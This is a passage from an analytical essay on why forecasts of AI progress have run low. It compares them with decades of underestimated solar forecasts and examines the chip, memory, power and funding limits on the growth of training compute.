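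*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows the same problem. It measures how well the model does when it cannot write out its reasoning before answering. An earlier analysis, *Think Fast*, used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that this kind of time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, GPT-6 Astra's was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The wider estimate runs from 8 minutes to an hour because the model came close to solving the whole set of tasks, but even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

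A steady trend doesn't show where growth will stop. METR says it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to time horizons because they have shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

A trend can also hold on benchmarks and still give forecasts that are too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's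 work, but it does not make the benchmark forecast wrong.

### Abilities with no trend to extend

Extrapolation helps least with tasks that AI cannot yet do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. Erdil argues that for other tasks, trends limit forecasters to today's abilities, and that even people who try to allow for new abilities tend to imagine current AI with somewhat wider skills. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which left out answering questions, programming, mathematics and generating images.

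Erdil finds the same habit in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect. He assumes that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would cut their costs by about 15%. A 15% cost reduction raises productivity by 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is only a better version of current language models. But the 20% stays fixed for the whole decade, so the estimate leaves out any task that AI learns to do later.

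The AI Digest survey included a small example of this. Respondents had no series of scores to extend when they estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. One event with a 30% forecast proves little, but respondents also underestimated how soon models would meaningfully help people with only basic training, which was part of OpenAI's definition of high risk. Many had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, which the definition also covered.

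Erdil instead reasons from the human brain. Developers can already match its estimated computing power, the compute it uses in 30 years of life and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from. They lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, while AI developers have used perhaps 10³⁰ in total. If the compute needed to find one is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between those figures, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 orders and gives developers a 20% chance of finding it. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

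The result depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly over such a wide range, and there is little evidence for doing that. Forecasts that reason from the brain can also still be too low. Cotra's 2020 report also started from biology, and its growth rate for algorithmic efficiency was far too low.

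## What happened to other technologies that forecasters kept underestimating?

AI forecasts have mostly been too low for about five years, which is not long enough to show how a run of errors like this ends. Some other technologies have longer histories, but a case is informative only if it has a series of dated forecasts that proved too low and good data on how the technology developed afterwards. Solar power has the best record of both.

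### Solar power

Every autumn the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the World Energy Outlook, a set of scenarios that run decades ahead. A study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine in April 2025, found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but its projections for solar were far too low.

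The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra made a well-known chart of these projections. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then assumed they would stay near that level. Its shorter-term forecasts were similar. After the world added a record 153 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity in 2015, the IEA expected 148 GW in 2016, 134 in 2017 and 131 in 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*.

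pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that annual additions had reached 800 GW by 2025, including 605 GW of solar. Annual additions had grown by about 18% a year over the decade. At that rate, a forecast of constant additions is too low by a factor of 1.2 after one year and 2.3 after five. The IEA corrected the level of additions in its forecasts every year but not their growth rate, so it kept making much the same error.

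Private analysts also underestimated solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* recalls that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to level off at 120–125 GW through 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast 124–157 GW for 2021 and later raised this to 160–209 GW. The table also includes a baseline scenario from the 2018 World Energy Outlook, which pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) criticised.

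| Source and year | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2016 | 131 GW of renewables added in 2018 | About 180 GW |
| IEA, 2018 | Solar additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | Solar additions of at most 125 GW a year through 2024 | About 540 GW in 2024 |
| IEA, October 2025 | Nearly 600 GW of solar added in 2025 | 605 GW |

### Why the error lasted

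The IEA does not present its long-range scenarios as forecasts. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), notes that the agency attaches no likelihoods to them. A scenario that leaves out future policies will be too low if governments keep adopting new ones. But this can't fully explain the underestimates, because the IEA's medium-term forecasts and those of private firms were also too low.

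Another part of the explanation is that forecasters expected costs to fall too slowly. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams that model the economy and climate. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline leaves costs at 77% of their original level, while a 15% decline leaves them at 20%.

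Way and colleagues think that limits imposed by modellers were an important cause of the underestimates. Many models included a minimum cost for solar or a cap on how fast countries could build it. Modellers added these limits because, in their models, cheaper solar leads to more building, which makes solar cheaper still, so without limits the models would project an impossible rate of installation. But nobody knew where the real limits were, and any such limit makes a projection more pessimistic. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums.

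The 2022 tournament participants who expected spending on AI training to level off reasoned similarly. Both groups were right that growth must have a limit but put that limit much too close.

### Has the gap closed?

The IEA revised its assumptions. According to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'*, it changed its estimate of financing costs in 2020, which raised its projections for renewables, and in 2021 it raised its near-term forecast for wind and solar by another 25%. By 2024 it expected solar generation to quadruple by 2030 and become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). Its forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, but this was an easy test because the forecast was reported in October, when most of the year was over (pv magazine USA, 2025, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast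 for solar growth*).

Growth in annual solar installations slowed sharply, from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the industry association SolarPower Europe reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The association expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, the first contraction in over two decades. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025* attributes the expected fall mainly to a 24% drop in China after policy changes there.

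The IEA also found that it had become too optimistic about some countries. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook* reports that in October 2025 the agency cut its forecast of renewable growth by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW. IEA's *Renewable electricity* explains that it cut its US forecast by almost half because tax credits would end earlier than expected and the government had restricted permits. The agency cut its forecast for China by only 5%, but that amounted to 129 GW.

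In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is about 600 GW a year, almost the same as in 2025. Annual additions also stay flat, at roughly their 2024 level, in one of the IEA's long-range scenarios, which assumes only current policies (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*).

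The IEA is still forecasting roughly constant additions, but now the market has stopped growing too. The agency had learned enough to raise its forecasts considerably before the slowdown, but the gap between forecast and actual additions seems to have closed mainly because growth slowed to the rate the IEA had assumed all along.

*"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) discusses a new book that still accuses the agency of consistent underestimation. The World Energy Outlook of December 2026, covered in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026), emphasises the uncertainty created by the Hormuz crisis. If the crisis speeds up the move to electricity, a flat forecast for solar could again be too low.

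### Wind and hydrogen

Way and colleagues report that energy modellers also underestimated the deployment of wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. These technologies have since had more mixed results than solar.

Wagenvoort forecast solar and wind from the growth patterns of 120 earlier technologies. For 2050, the median solar forecast is above nearly all the scenarios in the UN climate panel's latest assessment, while the median wind forecast is below many of them. Modellers who had been too pessimistic about both may now be too optimistic about wind. But many of these scenarios start from a climate target and work backwards, so they are weak evidence of what the modellers expected.

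Hydrogen is a clearer example of forecasting errors changing direction. Modellers had overestimated the cost of electrolysers, but the 2022 tournament's forecasts for green hydrogen were too optimistic. However, the two groups were forecasting different quantities, and the price of hydrogen also depends on the price of electricity.

### Chips, genomes and mobile phones

Several better-known examples lack good records showing that forecasters repeatedly guessed too low. In the most popular one, the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s that about 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. The United States alone had more than 100 million subscribers by then. People usually know the story from a 1999 article in *The Economist* rather than from McKinsey's report. Even if the figure is right, it is a single forecast, so it is weak evidence of how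 long a bias lasts.

The cost of sequencing a human genome is well documented, but there is no series of forecasts like the IEA's to show whether people kept underestimating how fast it would fall. Data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute show that it fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in late 2007. The decline then sped up, as new machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel cut the cost to less than $8,000 within four years. It later slowed, with the cost falling only from about $1,200 in 2015 to about $500 in 2022.

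Forecasters who extrapolated processor clock speeds, by contrast, were too high. For decades, chipmakers could reduce a transistor's voltage as they made it smaller, so the heat from each square millimetre of chip stayed about the same while the chip ran faster. This trend, known as Dennard scaling, failed in the mid-2000s because at lower voltages too much current leaked through transistors that were meant to be off. Around 2000, Intel expected to sell 10 GHz processors by about 2011. Its chips reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors today run at about 6 GHz.

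Predictions of the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, were often premature. In the 1980s many engineers thought that printing circuits with light would stop working for features smaller than about one micrometre. Manufacturers went far below that by using shorter wavelengths, new materials and transistors that stand up from the chip's surface. Progress did slow, and in 2015 Intel said that a doubling was taking about two and a half years instead of two. Most of these predictions were informal, so nobody can measure their average error the way Hoekstra could for solar forecasts.

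### How well cost trends extrapolate

Individual stories can't show how often a trend continues, so several researchers have tested extrapolation on many technologies at once. They mostly use two rules. A generalised Moore's law says that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

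where a and w are constants for the technology. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, cost falls exponentially at rate w × r, so the two rules give the same forecast. They differ only when production growth changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same sign and similar size, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate.

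Nagy and colleagues compared such rules in 2013 and concluded that technological progress is forecastable. In a passage that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, they report that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% for each year ahead. If the square root grows in a straight line from near zero, the logarithmic error itself quadruples when the forecast looks twice as far ahead, so the 2.5% is not the yearly error in the forecasts.

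Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the source of these errors using data on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by an average amount each year plus a random shock. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of standard deviation σ, a forecaster who estimates the average from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead has an error with variance

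σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. If σ is 10%, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.7 if based on five past changes and 1.5 if based on twenty. Forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, so extrapolation has no lasting bias in this model, but only because the model assumes the average rate never changes.

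Way and colleagues report tests of a version of Wright's law on 50 technologies. Researchers estimated cost trends using only the data available at chosen past dates, then made about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead of those dates. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. A Wright's law forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, was also far more accurate than the IEA's or the climate modellers' projections from that time.

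When Way and colleagues tested the method on solar, wind and the other energy technologies, they supplied it with the actual amounts that people later built. A real forecaster would also have had to predict those amounts, which the IEA got wrong. The uncertainty is large even when deployment is known. In a scenario with a rapid move to clean energy, the 95% interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20.

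### Predicting the ceiling

Most technologies eventually follow an S-curve, with slow early growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. Wagenvoort shows why fitting an S-curve from the start tends to produce forecasts that are too low, even though an exponential fit must eventually fail.

The standard S-curve is

Y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

where L is the final level, k is the growth rate and t₀ is the time when Y reaches half of L. Early on, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula becomes approximately

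Y ≈ L × e^(−k × t₀) × e^(k × t)

Early data are enough to estimate the growth rate k and the product of the first two factors, but not the ceiling L on its own. A curve with twice the ceiling fits almost equally well if its midpoint is slightly later, by 2.3 years at a growth rate of 0.3 a year.

In 10,000 simulations, Wagenvoort fitted such curves to noisy data from technologies that had reached only 5% of their final level. The median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value, and the bias lasted until 30–40% of the curve was visible. Another common fitting method gave a median of about 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The better method estimated the growth rate with little bias, so forecasters could get a technology's growth rate right and still expect it to stop growing much too soon.

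METR avoids fitting an S-curve to time horizons for a similar reason. Forecasters can still account for limits, but they need evidence for a ceiling from outside the curve, such as the physics of a chip or the amount of money available.

### Stacks of S-curves

Some people think forecasters underestimate progress because they focus too much on the drivers they can see. When someone identifies the driver behind a capability's exponential growth, sceptics reply, often correctly, that this driver will run out. When it does, another takes its place and the capability keeps growing. On this view, a long exponential is a stack of S-curves, each from a different driver.

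By this argument, well-informed people could make the error repeatedly because existing obstacles are concrete, while the method that will get around them may not exist yet. Computing fits this description fairly well. When clock speeds stopped rising, chipmakers put several processing cores on one chip, and much demanding work moved to graphics chips with thousands of small processors. DNA sequencing became much cheaper after laboratories switched to a different technology. In AI, reinforcement learning might similarly sustain progress if gains from pre-training shrink.

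But the next driver may not arrive on time. The argument is compatible with a flat stretch of two years or twenty, and a five-year forecast depends heavily on which it is. AI research itself had periods of reduced funding and interest in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, although computer chess kept improving through them. World population growth seemed exponential for a long time, then slowed after the 1960s, and no new driver restored it.

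Whether a trend continued also depends on the measure. The clear trend in clock speed ended, but the trend in computing power continued because people could use many processors at once. That helps with graphics and training neural networks, but much less with programs that must do one step after another. The stacked S-curve argument can never be proved wrong if we choose afterwards whichever measure kept growing.

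A more serious objection is that people pick the examples because they succeeded. Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and industry has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power grew in the 1970s about as fast as solar and wind did later, but its costs rose and its growth levelled off. Wagenvoort's sample of 120 technologies has a similar problem, because it includes only those with a complete S-curve, which excludes technologies that failed early.

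This weakens the argument as a general rule about technology, but weakens it less for AI, which has already improved quickly for years. Way and colleagues find that technologies with falling costs tend to keep improving at steady rates. AI is more like those technologies than like carbon capture, and the relevant comparison is with other technologies that were improving quickly while the main drivers of their progress were under strain. Nobody has assembled an unselected list of such cases.

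### How much these cases can say about AI

Without such a list, the cases can't show how likely the bias in AI forecasts is to continue. There are too few of them, and they are not independent. Many of the same forecasters covered solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, using related models and making similar mistakes, so counting the four technologies as separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence.

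These cases can still rule out some simple claims. The IEA's solar forecasts were too low for well over a decade even though it received new data every year, so regular feedback does not always remove a bias quickly. Intel's clock-speed forecast and the recent hydrogen forecasts were too optimistic, so a history of faster-than-expected progress does not make it safe to expect more. The solar case also shows that a forecast can become accurate without much improvement in the forecaster's method.

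The solar case probably applies better to AI forecasters who assume that growth will stop than to those who extrapolate. The median respondent in the AI Digest survey anticipated most of the progress on benchmarks in 2025, while the IEA had assumed almost no growth in annual solar additions. Clock speed is the more relevant warning for people who now extend METR's trend. Their forecasts will do well as long as the trend lasts but will be too high, perhaps by a lot, if it breaks.

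AI is also changing much faster than solar did. Way and colleagues estimate that solar energy grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years, doubling about every 23 months. Five doublings took more than nine years, enough time for the IEA to publish nine more outlooks and compare each with the outcome. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, five doublings take 20 months, so AI forecasters have far less time to notice an error before it becomes large.

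## Can spending on computing power keep growing?

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of a training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year. This cannot go on for very long. If GPT-4.5 cost $400 million in early 2025, the same growth would raise the cost of a run to about $210 billion in early 2030 and $9 trillion in 2033. AI forecasters need to know roughly when compute growth will slow and by how much, because, as the solar forecasts showed, knowing that growth has a limit is not enough.

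### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Longer runs therefore supplied about a third of the growth. (The three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some of the figures are missing for many models.)

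Recent growth is harder to measure because the leading developers publish less. Epoch AI gives the fivefold estimate a 90% confidence interval of four to six, but the largest training run it could identify, for xAI's Grok 4, dates from 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Any claim about whether the trend held through 2026 is partly a guess.

Training runs cannot usefully keep getting longer. A developer who wants a model by a certain date must choose when to start training. An earlier start allows more training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If those improve at a combined exponential rate g per year, a run of d years gives effective compute proportional to

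d × e^(−g × d)

which is greatest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. A 12-month run would use 40% more chip time and yield about 6% less effective compute.

Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and would be about 12 months if their efficiency only doubled each year.

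Once training runs stop getting longer, their compute can grow only as fast as the hardware developers devote to them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that growth at about 2.4-fold a year. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, if they can get them.

### Spending is growing faster than the chip supply

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. But 2023 was unusual, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock is the sum of past purchases, so its growth should fall towards 2.5-fold a year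 if purchases keep growing at that rate.

Spending has not slowed. In October 2026 the market research firm TrendForce estimated that the capital expenditure of nine large American and Chinese cloud companies, meaning what they spend on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, would be $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). A year earlier, TrendForce had forecast far less for 2026 in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), and it then raised its forecast repeatedly.

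| Forecast | Companies | Capital expenditure in 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2025 | 8 | $520 billion | about 24% |
| TrendForce, November 2025 | 8 | over $600 billion | 40% |
| TrendForce, February 2026 | 8 | over $710 billion | 61% |
| TrendForce, May 2026 | 9 | $830 billion | 79% |
| EconoTimes, on TrendForce's October 2026 forecast | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

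If the last figure is about right, the first was too low by a factor of nearly 1.7, even after allowing for the added company. Underpredicting a driver of AI progress by this much is striking because TrendForce specialises in this market and was forecasting only 15 months ahead.

Much of the extra money went into higher prices, so forecasts of compute were not necessarily as wrong as forecasts of spending. AI chips need a great deal of fast memory, and memory has become scarce. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce forecast that the contract price of server memory would rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. It also forecast that memory would make up 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending growing by 50%. At those rates, every $100 spent in 2026 would become $150 in 2027. The amount spent on memory would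 rise from $47 to $102, while the amount spent on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

That may be too extreme, since it is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that AI server shipments will grow by almost 36% in 2027. But revenue from those servers is expected to grow by more than 90%, which implies a 40% rise in the average price. More powerful chips account for some of that increase, and more expensive parts account for much of the rest. TrendForce also says that some suppliers now ask for payment in advance, so part of the 2026 total may be for equipment that arrives later.

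Epoch AI's data fit this explanation. Newly installed computing power worldwide grew 2.7-fold in 2025, and as of November 2026, growth in chip sales since 2024 averaged 2.5-fold. Compute growth therefore doesn't seem to have sped up in 2026, although spending growth did. Someone who converts capital expenditure into compute at last year's prices will overestimate how much compute it buys.

Memory may limit quantities as well as raise prices. TrendForce expects the supply of memory for servers and AI chips to grow by only 27% in 2027. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold, each unit of it will have about half as much memory. Chip designers can economise, and TrendForce expects them to, but halving memory within a year would be difficult for large models, which need a lot of it. However, the supply of the chips themselves can still jump. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Broadcom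 TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.)

### Longer waits for bigger projects

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. It estimated that the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in a lab's investment.

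| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

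Long lead times would not slow growth much if investors paid for everything at once. But nobody knows how profitable a thousandfold increase in compute would be, so investors should prefer to increase it about tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next increase. Each step then takes longer than the last. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the growing delays push that back to about 2035.

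So far investors have not waited. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, which is above the 2.2-fold trend. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). Signing contracts years ahead lets companies build several steps at the same time, but it also means they cannot stop if the returns disappoint.

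Construction has also been faster than the table suggests. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The lead-time analysis projected Meta's Hyperion, a gigawatt-class data centre, for late 2029 or 2030. But by November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre, xAI's Colossus 2.

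Chip factories have not held AI back much yet, and a discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post on the limits of compute growth, suggests why. One commenter estimated that AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so Nvidia and others could expand by taking capacity from phone and computer chips. Once AI has taken most of that capacity, further growth requires new factories. Another commenter expected AI to reach that point around 2028. A factory that takes four to five years to build must have been under way by 2024 to help by then.

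### How long can the leading labs outgrow the industry?

A second way for the leading labs to grow faster than the supply of chips is to take a larger share of it. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) sets out the limits of this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose adverts and videos used much of the rest.

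Suppose the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

which reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after just under five. Counting from the end of 2025, that is late 2030. The date is sensitive to world supply. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two labs reach 80% in just under three years, or around the end of 2028.

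Even 80% seems too high, because Google, Meta and xAI want the same chips. By You's rough estimates, these three and the two leaders together already had nearly half of the world total. The leaders' growth can also slow before they reach that limit. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, growth will slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

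Once the labs can't increase their share of total compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year, because chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold. Spending of $1 trillion would have to rise to over $7 trillion two years later. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

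Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stayed flat, the world's stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, then settle towards 1.5-fold a year as chips improved. This estimate ignores old chips wearing out and assumes that memory prices don't cancel the improvement. A lab can also devote a larger share of its compute to training. The lead-time analysis projected that this alone would keep training compute growing fivefold for another one to two years.

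Serving customers takes up chips that labs could otherwise use for training. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. However, the same chips can now serve more customers. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity to run models as agents, where demand has grown especially fast, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. This efficiency could free chips for training, though a company short of cash may prefer to sell more tokens.

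### Electricity

Power is the other physical limit. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. The labs' power use is growing very fast, though more slowly than their compute, because each generation of chips does more work per watt.

As a rough projection, if OpenAI and Anthropic each reach 12 GW by the end of 2027 and then keep growing 2.5-fold a year, together they would need to add 36 GW in 2028 and 90 GW in 2029. The increase in 2029 alone would match the electricity use of about 90 million homes, and power companies seem unlikely to supply that much to two customers so quickly.

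Power companies might respond by building faster. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. The lead-time analysis assumed that AI companies would manage it in two to three, so plants that supply electricity in 2029 need to be under way by about 2027. Epoch AI's figure of about two years to build a gigawatt data centre suggests that developers have found enough power so far, but it is weaker evidence that they could find 90 GW in a single year.

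### Who pays?

*Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that funding will be the first limit on the growth of training compute. The post estimates that the raw compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, with spending growing 2.35-fold and cheaper computing accounting for the rest. At that pace, a system costing about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by a $140 billion system in 2028, which the post calls "borderline plausible", and a $770 billion system in 2030, which it considers out of reach unless AI has become hugely profitable. Once spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years.

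Commenters found this somewhat too pessimistic. One estimated growth after the slowdown at 1.56-fold a year, partly because chip production would keep expanding. Others noted that competition could reduce Nvidia's large profit margins on its chips. According to the post's reply, removing those margins altogether would save less than three of the 22 years. This seems right, because a one-time price cut can't sustain growth year after year.

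The case for an earlier financial limit became stronger in autumn 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months before and 20% below the company's internal target. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount it sought. It reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the present rate, but much less if compute spending triples again.

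The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are under strain as well. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026, it was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, which owns Google, and −$2.1 billion at Meta, but $18.6 billion at Microsoft (Wang 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). The rating agency S&P expects six of the largest companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Until then they must borrow, issue shares or run down their savings. S&P is also watching their long-term contracts, which resemble debt because the companies have to pay whether or not they need the capacity.

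A few quarters of negative cash flow are normal during a building boom, and Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine. The same companies' cloud revenue was growing quickly, by 39% in a year at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google. Amazon plans to spend considerably more in 2027 than the $220 billion it expects to spend in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined 2026 guidance of the four biggest American spenders slipped from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted to spend less.

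Anthropic's results are the best evidence against the financial argument. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter is still 4.6-fold a year. If that continued, it would be more than enough to pay for quadrupling compute. By the end of October, annualised revenue had reached $81 billion. In November the company went public and raised $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

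OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn therefore seems to reflect customers leaving for competitors more than a shortage of customers across the industry. At their latest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $131 billion a year, so a $140 billion training system in 2028 seems more plausible than it did in 2025. A $770 billion system in 2030 would still require revenue to grow several-fold. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the third quarter, mainly because compute bought on short contracts is expensive, and it owes an average of over $100 billion a year on its commitments until 2030. If its growth slows much further, those commitments will become a burden on the whole industry, because cloud companies are building data centres expecting Anthropic to pay for them.

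### When the limits bind

These limits don't all take effect at the same time. The dates in the table are rough, and several depend on growth rates that have changed a lot within two years.

| Limit | When it would bind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory supply | Already, and through 2027 | A dollar buys less compute |
| Length of training runs | Around 2027 | Training compute grows about 2.4-fold a year unless developers add chips faster |
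| Advanced chip factories | Around 2028 | Chip production grows only as fast as new factories open |
| Labs' share of world compute | End of 2028 to late 2030 | Leading labs grow no faster than the industry |
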